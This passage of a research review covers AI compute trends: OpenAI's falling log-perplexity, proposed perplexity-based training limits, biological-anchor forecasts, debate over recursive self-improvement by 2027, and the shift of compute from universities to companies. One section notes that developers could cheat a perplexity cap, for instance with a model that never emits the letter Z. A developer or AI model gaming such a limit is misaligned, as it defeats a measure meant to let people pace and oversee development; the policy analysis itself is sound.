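gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, gives a more detailed version of that explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had unused room to grow, because its data centres had expanded in the meantime, and it could carry out several increases in scale in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and a later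 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would be long enough, since outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

The slow progress before 2026 fits this account, because a scaling law predicts little improvement in prediction error when pre-training compute grows little. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and had barely lower log-perplexity. During that period, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and OpenAI focused on RL.

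A rough calculation also favours gw. How much effective compute the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 took depends on the floor, the error that no model can remove. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test, but it must be below 0.68 if Pachocki's next range is within reach. With the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, the fall would take about 3 times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, 13 times if it were 0.5 and 370 times if it were 0.68. Growth of 15 times a year would have multiplied effective compute by about 13,000 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, so the level OpenAI reached in 2026 needs no new source of progress. The exponent comes from different models and a different kind of text, so the calculation shows at most that a backlog would be enough.

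The chart also can't rule out a contribution from AI systems, because it would look much the same if capable coding agents had helped researchers work through the backlog faster.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, raised another objection, about the test data. The test consists of OpenAI's own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did, so they may have improved faster at code than at everything else. Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and his main result hardly changed. This makes the choice of test data look less important in general, but his models came from other companies, so OpenAI could still have shifted its own training towards code in 2026.

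OpenAI's test set is also fairly small, so chance could move individual points up or down. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect them all similarly. A change in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, could also distort the results. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Without a correction, the new tokenizer could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it couldn't by itself make the error fall faster from February 2026 onwards.

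The chart can't show whether more compute explains the acceleration, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same measurements plotted against training FLOP. If the newest models lay on the same curve as the older ones, more compute would explain the acceleration. If they lay below it, better algorithms or data would have to account for the difference.

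### Limits based on prediction error

Pachocki published the data to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to train past a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

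A fixed limit on prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, has an advantage over a fixed limit on training compute because it already accounts for better pre-training algorithms. If algorithms become several times more efficient each year, the same FLOP limit permits a stronger model every year.

It takes no account of RL, as Pachocki acknowledges. If Ivanov's estimate held for closed models, a cap on log-perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers under a cap would have more reason to put their effort into RL and longer reasoning.

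Comparing models across companies is also hard, because companies use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft could compare directly because it had access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer. Its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on that set. Other companies would need a shared test and a unit such as error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version, in which developers stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. It concludes that this would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could cheat. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z could be as capable as any other, yet it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it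 gives some of the actual tokens a probability of zero. An inspector would notice the missing letter, but less obvious tricks might work.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss (log-perplexity) an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He is more cautious about using it to set a limit, and writes that a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks. Loss seems much more useful as one of several measurements than as the only one.

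### Forecasts that start from compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* is the most detailed attempt to use compute to predict when advanced AI will arrive. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, then when somebody would be willing and able to pay for it.

She based her compute estimates on biology. Her central guess for the human brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, and a person turns 32 after about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of evolution might have performed about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most of the weight in her forecast to estimates in between, which assumed a network with roughly the brain's computing power and used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. Her median date was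 around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Google's PaLM passed the lowest of these amounts in 2022, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much, but neither model transformed the economy. Cotra gave the lowest anchor only 5% of the weight, so this is weak evidence against the forecast as a whole, but it shows that the amount of compute only loosely determines what a model can do.

The report's growth rates have proved less accurate. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest run would double every two years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, compared with 15 under the more recent estimates. Starting from Grok 4, reaching the evolution anchor would take 36 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.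 Physical and financial limits make 12 more years at the faster rate very unlikely, but even a forecaster who accepted every biological assumption would get very different dates from the two rates.

Newer work uses measured abilities to forecast the effects of slower compute growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. They also assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. Under these assumptions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they forecast that some milestones would come much later than the existing trend implies. For example, models would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later.

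The table applies the same proportional rule to several rates of compute growth. It starts from METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and counts 167 hours as a working month.

| Situation | Compute growth per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Time to go from one-hour to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 5× | 7 months | 4 years |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 9 months | 5 years |
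| Budgets grow 50% a year | 2.2× | 14 months | 9 years |
| Budgets stay flat | 1.49× | 28 months | 17 years |

A modest slowdown in compute growth delays the milestone by about a year, and a severe one by more than a decade. But the rule fits recent data poorly. By METR's newer estimates, the time horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as before, while training compute for the largest models has kept growing at nearly the same rate. Either the growth of RL has caused a temporary deviation from the rule, or progress no longer depends on training compute in the way the rule assumes. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms without more compute, which forecasters of much faster progress expect.

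### Whether progress will slow from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, for reasons he gives in a series of essays on what developers gain from additional compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he read the charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Raising the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute for inference, or about 10,000 times as much for RL.

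Developers could sustain such increases in RL compute only while RL was a small part of the budget. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL adds 9% to the total. If RL already uses as much as pre-training, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Reasoning can't keep getting longer indefinitely either, because it increases the compute needed for every answer. Once both use a lot of compute, progress has to come from growth in total compute, which is also limited.

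*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion from the time of Grok 4 and GPT-5, makes a similar argument, attributing the recent acceleration in METR's time horizon to RL catching up with pre-training. If so, the long-term trend moves forward once, by less than a year, and growth then returns to its earlier rate.

The evidence for faster progress is newer. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. It found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from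 the public version. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. Pachocki also thinks AI could conceivably produce a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a different explanation for the Anthropic figures. When ECI scores are separated by company, the 2024 acceleration appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, so large-scale RL may have given both companies the same one-time boost, a year later at Anthropic. If so, there is no reason to expect another doubling.

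This explanation can't explain OpenAI's log-perplexity, because RL does not affect a base model's error. A sceptic also needs gw's account of delayed pre-training. Both accounts are plausible, and both describe gains that run out. But together they require two separate one-time events in about a year, whereas AI assistance could have contributed to both.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* questions forecasts of AI capability using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of very fast progress, would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. Four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder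 jobs, which would hide some improvement. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat forecasts of benchmark scores as forecasts of what AI will do in a workplace.

OpenAI's next base models will help distinguish between these views. If the company has mainly been working through a backlog, its models' log-perplexity should soon fall more slowly than 0.156 a year, unless it keeps increasing pre-training compute very quickly. If AI systems are now finding better training methods, log-perplexity could keep falling at that rate with much less additional compute. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if OpenAI published each model's training compute and log-perplexity.

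## How the largest runs moved from universities to companies

In the early 2010s, university laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale machine-learning models, meaning those whose compute was in the top quarter for their time. By the early 2020s, they produced about 10%. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) calculated these shares in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* from a dataset of 650 notable models. Teams consisting only of company researchers have dominated large-scale training since 2017, and they trained about 81% of the large-scale models in 2022.

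A model can count as notable because many people use it, which favours companies with many customers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only for reasons like this, so this bias is unlikely to explain the move from universities to companies.

Universities fell furthest behind in self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data and include large language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. The team trained it on government supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

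The gap has since widened. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 (91.6%), and universities alone produced one. The list comes from Epoch AI's database, whose newer rule on training cost favours companies.

Universities still publish most AI research, accounting for 68.1% of publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for companies. But papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023).

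### What a very large run requires

Cost is the most obvious obstacle for a university. Sevilla and colleagues cited outside estimates ranging from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) compares the AlphaGo Zero figure with the $90 million annual budget of the world's largest robotics laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon University. Training AlphaGo Zero would have used nearly two-fifths of that budget. Training costs have since risen by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year.

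Companies also had ways to recover their costs. AlphaGo was the subject of a documentary and AlphaStar played in public competitions, and Sevilla and colleagues thought this attention might have justified the expense. OpenAI charged customers to use GPT-3. A university can't normally earn back the cost of such a run, and has to find a grant or sponsor first.

Sevilla and colleagues couldn't verify their hypothesis that company budgets jumped around 2016, and the cost estimates are too rough to test it. At GPT-3's cost per operation, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $2 million by OpenAI's count of its compute and about $10,000 by Epoch AI's newer count. The $35 million figure must therefore include the games the program played against itself and also be based on much higher prices. The data on who trained the large models are more reliable. Company teams took the lead in 2017, soon after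 the supposed jump in budgets. That timing fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a steady rise in spending.

Companies could also get computing more cheaply than universities. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have both leading AI research groups and large cloud-computing businesses, so their researchers can often use the company's data centres free or at reduced prices. Other developers found partners. Microsoft, for example, reportedly gave OpenAI $500 million in computing credits. Universities generally have to buy or rent chips.

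Besiroglu and colleagues found that in papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the company-affiliated teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

A very large run also needs specialist engineers. They have to divide the model, which doesn't fit in one chip's memory, among many chips, keep those chips exchanging results efficiently, and deal with hardware failures during the run. Doctoral students working alone or in small groups do much of the machine-learning research at universities, and few have this experience.

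Mistakes are expensive at this scale. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of them in, and the company couldn't justify the cost of retraining the model. For a university, one failed run could use up an entire grant.

### How companies came to own the largest machines

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied who owns AI supercomputers. They counted a system as one if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. They ran automated web searches for each 12-day period, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand.

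The dataset used by Pilz and colleagues covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To estimate growth rates, they used the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. The table gives these rates and compares the leading systems at the start and end of the period.

| | Summit, Oak Ridge, 2019 | Colossus, xAI, March 2025 | Growth per year among leading systems |
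|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.5× |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.6× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9× |

Performance doubled about every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, so power use grew more slowly than performance.

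These machines grew fast enough to support the growth in training runs. The performance of the largest company systems, measured in the fastest number format each supported, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. The length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these rates give a 4.2-fold annual increase in compute, which matches the growth Epoch AI found for frontier models. Throughout the period, the largest company system had about ten times the performance that the largest known training run needed.

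In 2019, the most powerful AI supercomputers belonged to governments. The performance of the leading public systems then grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, while that of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of eight. By March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost.

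The share of total computing performance in the dataset owned by companies rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and systems with mixed ownership made up the rest. Some of this change is unrelated to research, because governments usually build a few systems for science, while a large technology company may build dozens, partly to serve its users.

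The dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments disclose more about their systems than companies do, so the true public share is probably below 15%. In the extreme case, if the dataset included every public system but only 15% of total capacity, the public share would be about 2%. The 2019 figure may be too high for the same reason, so the size of the shift is less certain than its direction.

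The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset in March 2025 and China had about 15%, compared with about 70% and 20% at the start of 2019. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was real or due to missing data.

The size of the American lead over China in computing power depends on the number format used to measure it. At 16-bit precision, systems in the United States have about five times as much computing power as those in China. When each chip is rated at the lowest precision it supports, the American systems are equivalent to 850,000 H100s and the Chinese systems to 110,000, a ratio of almost eight to one. The European Union's systems are equivalent to 50,000.

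Britain, Germany and Japan were once prominent in public supercomputing but play only a small part in AI supercomputing. Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to the move from public to private ownership, since most of the leading cloud and AI companies were already American. But a system's location doesn't determine who uses it, because companies rent out much of this computing capacity over the internet.

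If anything, the largest systems have since grown faster than the trend. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2026 would equal 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts xAI's Colossus 2 at three times that.

### Whether compute pushed universities out

Neil Thompson, who led the 2020 study predicting that deep learning would become unsustainable, told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". The evidence is mixed, because companies gained several advantages at about the same time.

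Ahmed and Wahed made the most direct attempt to isolate the effect. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and others on subjects such as software engineering. They treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock that transformed AI research but hardly affected the other subjects.

They then used a method called generalised synthetic control. It combines data from the conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each type of organisation would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The difference between that estimate and the actual number is the estimated effect of deep learning.

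| Type of organisation | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The increase for technology companies is large relative to their average of 23 papers a year at each computer science conference, but the top 50 universities gained almost as much. By this measure, deep learning concentrated AI research in companies and elite universities, which often worked together. Lower-ranked universities lost ground, but deep learning did not push out universities as a whole.

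The study measures the effect of deep learning, which isn't the same as the effect of compute, because deep learning also increased the value of large datasets and of the few people who knew how to use the new methods. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the wording of the papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either elite or other universities did. Compute could explain this, but so could data or skills. The shock was also not entirely sudden, since speech researchers had begun to adopt deep networks before 2012.

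Besiroglu and colleagues estimated compute use by counting terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in about 1.2 million publications across 25 areas of machine learning. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in these terms went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. This is a correlation, and compute use may have risen because companies entered the areas with the best commercial prospects and brought their computers with them.

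The main rival explanation is that companies hired more of the researchers. A 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, introduced in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, examines companies' hold on researchers and data as well as computing power. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work in industry. By 2020, almost 70% did. Ahmed and Wahed cite research finding that companies also hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Companies paid some AI scientists millions of dollars a year. Hiring mattered especially in deep learning, because much of the knowledge came from experience and was hard to learn from papers.

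The transformer shows how much researchers could matter even when compute was cheap. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 with experiments that used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet, an amount many universities could have afforded. But researchers and compute overlap as explanations for the move to companies, because better computers help companies attract researchers.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* lists data, along with computing power and skilled people, as a reason for companies' dominance. But private data can't explain every case. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it generated itself, so DeepMind's advantage there had to come from its computers and staff.

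Some academics may have preferred smaller questions. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is more varied than company research, and that small improvements in a well-explored area interest companies more than academics. But many academics wanted more compute than they could get. Academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national research computing platform has grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform has met only about 20% of it.

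University researchers also had some access to a public supercomputer large enough to train GPT-3. In June 2020, just after OpenAI published GPT-3, the US government's Summit was still the most powerful AI supercomputer in the Pilz dataset. At 25% utilisation, the figure Epoch AI cites for GPT-3's own run, Summit could have done the same arithmetic in just over four days. A real run would probably have taken longer, and university researchers had to share Summit with many other sciences. The public sector lacked a team with the engineers, the priority on the machine and the desire to devote it to one language model.

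That argument has become weaker as the gap between company and public machines has grown. By 2025 the leading company system was several times as powerful as any known public one, and companies were spending billions of dollars on a single site. Compute was therefore probably one of several causes of the early shift, and has since become a much greater barrier to reversing it.

### Studying models that companies have trained

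Universities can study large models without training them. When a company releases a model's parameters, researchers can test the model, examine its inner workings and adapt it to new tasks for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became a standard subject of this kind of research. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the NeurIPS papers of 2018 to 2022 for mentions of BERT and its close relatives, then checked which papers studied or built on them. The number that did more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. The count includes work by company researchers, so it indicates how useful the release was overall but doesn't measure how much it helped universities.

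According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model but not inspect its parameters. The second most common choice was to release the parameters without restrictions.

Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models. With only a model's parameters, outsiders can study what it does, but they can't repeat the training with one change to find out why. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that university-only teams released their code about 81% of the time and company-only teams about 49%.

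When developers do publish details, outsiders can find important errors without much compute, as the correction of DeepMind's Chinchilla formula showed.

Training smaller models is another way to take part. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but performs comparably on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

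Researchers can't learn everything about large models from small ones. For example, the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute, so a small experiment would understate it. Academics can rent chips to test an idea at a larger scale, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be too expensive for them.

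## Who holds the compute now and who can build a frontier model

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and, like universities, depend on other organisations' chips. The technology companies that own the most hardware use only part of it for frontier models, so they are not always the largest users of compute.

### Owning, renting and using

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth.

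Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of its Gemini models. It divides the other half between Google DeepMind and other uses, such as recommending videos. Recommendation systems used roughly half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

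In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's compute the leading developers used. Manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but customers hadn't yet installed all of them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power capacity. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI used the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumed a mix of old and new ones. If the 1.9 GW includes cooling and other overheads, the true number of H100-equivalents could be up to 30% lower.

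OpenAI's spending is consistent with the figures for its computing capacity. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If growth was steadily exponential, capacity averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year. The spending then works out to about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a normal rental price.

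In September, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers, including xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes the method, which draws many random values for each uncertain quantity, such as the mix of chips, and reports the median result. The last two columns compare these medians with the two estimates of the world total.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
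|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

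OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18% of the larger total, within the 15% to 20% range that Epoch AI gave in May. The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but this depends on how quickly customers install their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would each be roughly 25% higher if they included the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run the two developers' models for their own cloud customers.

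How much compute a developer has for research and training also depends on how much it uses to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If Anthropic's split at the end of 2025 was similar to its split in early 2026, it had about 790,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, compared with OpenAI's 870,000, a much smaller gap than the one between their totals.

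### Renting from a competitor

In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train its own models. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year.

The arrangement has since grown much larger. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's owner, about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, though it can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, when most of the payments had presumably not started.

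Even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. It reportedly pays $900 million a month for 110,000 of them, according to the blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. This is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price (the price of renting without a long contract).

xAI carried out the largest known training run, but its customers and competitors now use much of its hardware. Owning a huge cluster evidently isn't enough to lead the field. A developer without one can still compete if it can pay, but it depends on suppliers that may also be rivals. Anthropic is trying to reduce that dependence by buying chips itself and installing them in rented data centres.

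### How far the leaders' share can rise

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates to illustrate what happens when leading companies grow faster than the industry. If two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, their share after *t* years is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

The two companies' share of compute doubles in about two and a half years. After five years it reaches 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. A few months later, the formula would put it above 100%.

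The result is sensitive to both growth rates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will slow towards the same rate.

| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world total | Time for a 20% share to double | Share after five years |
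|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | Reaches 100% after 3.4 years |
| 3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.8 years | 50% |

Once the leaders have most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry's spending would then have to rise 2.7-fold annually, even if performance per dollar kept improving by a factor of 1.49 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

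Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects compute to concentrate faster. Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. He expects the world to add 30 GW of capacity in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips does three to five times as much computation per watt as the last, so the newest half would supply more compute than all the older capacity.

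Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes an April 2026 investor memo in which OpenAI expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 7 to 8 GW in 2027. Half of the capacity Patel expects to be added in 2028 is 35 GW, so his forecast requires both companies to expand much faster than OpenAI then planned. Anthropic has since signed large contracts, but the forecast still looks at least a year too early.

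### Two effects of greater efficiency

A growing share for the leaders doesn't necessarily mean that fewer organisations can build a capable model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two opposing effects of cheaper training. In their model, a developer's money buys operations and the operations produce performance:

performance = *f*(*h*(investment)),

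where *h* is the number of operations that a given sum buys and *f* is the performance that a given number of operations produces. Better chips raise *h*, and better algorithms raise *f*.

The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a network to recognise ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys higher performance, which also helps the richest developers. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker and colleagues applied them to training data.

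If recent rates continue, with performance per dollar improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, each dollar will go about 4.5 times as far every year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $22 million in a year, $5 million in two years and just over $1 million in three. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match today's leading model in about a year and a half, but the leader would also have advanced, so the follower would remain a year and a half behind if neither changed its budget.

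But the leaders' budgets are not fixed. If the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold each year and the follower's stays flat, the tenfold difference grows to more than 120-fold after two years. The follower would then need over three years to match the leader's newest model.

Pilz and colleagues argue that followers could catch up completely in some cases. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer gives a useful advantage in that task. But a company that leads early may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into products they already use. In areas such as financial trading and litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small advantage can be valuable.

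### How far behind the followers are

Most developers of open-weight models have much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so comparing their models with the best closed ones helps test whether a developer with less money can build a frontier model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

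These two measures don't agree well. The best scores rise by about 14 points a year, so 8 points represent almost seven months of progress, and GPT-5.5 came out more than eight months after GPT-5. So four months probably understates the lag.

The same data include training compute for some of the models.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
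| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a saving that large should take about four years. The saving compared with GPT-5 is about 11-fold, which should take more than two years. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, so these ratios could be far off. But even if either ratio were wrong by a factor of three, Kimi K2.5 would have caught up faster than algorithmic progress alone predicts.

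Followers can catch up this quickly partly because they can use published methods, build on models that others have released and train on answers written by stronger models. The simple version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that each developer has access only to models it trained itself. The comparison with Grok 4 also makes the saving look larger than it was. OpenAI's o3 had reached the same score three months earlier, so xAI probably got less from each operation than its rivals did.

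Training Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or four weeks on 6,000 chips. Many companies could afford that, though they would also have to pay for experiments and skilled staff. Z.ai spent about 4% as much on R&D compute in the year to June 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later became the leading open-weight model in cyber security, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

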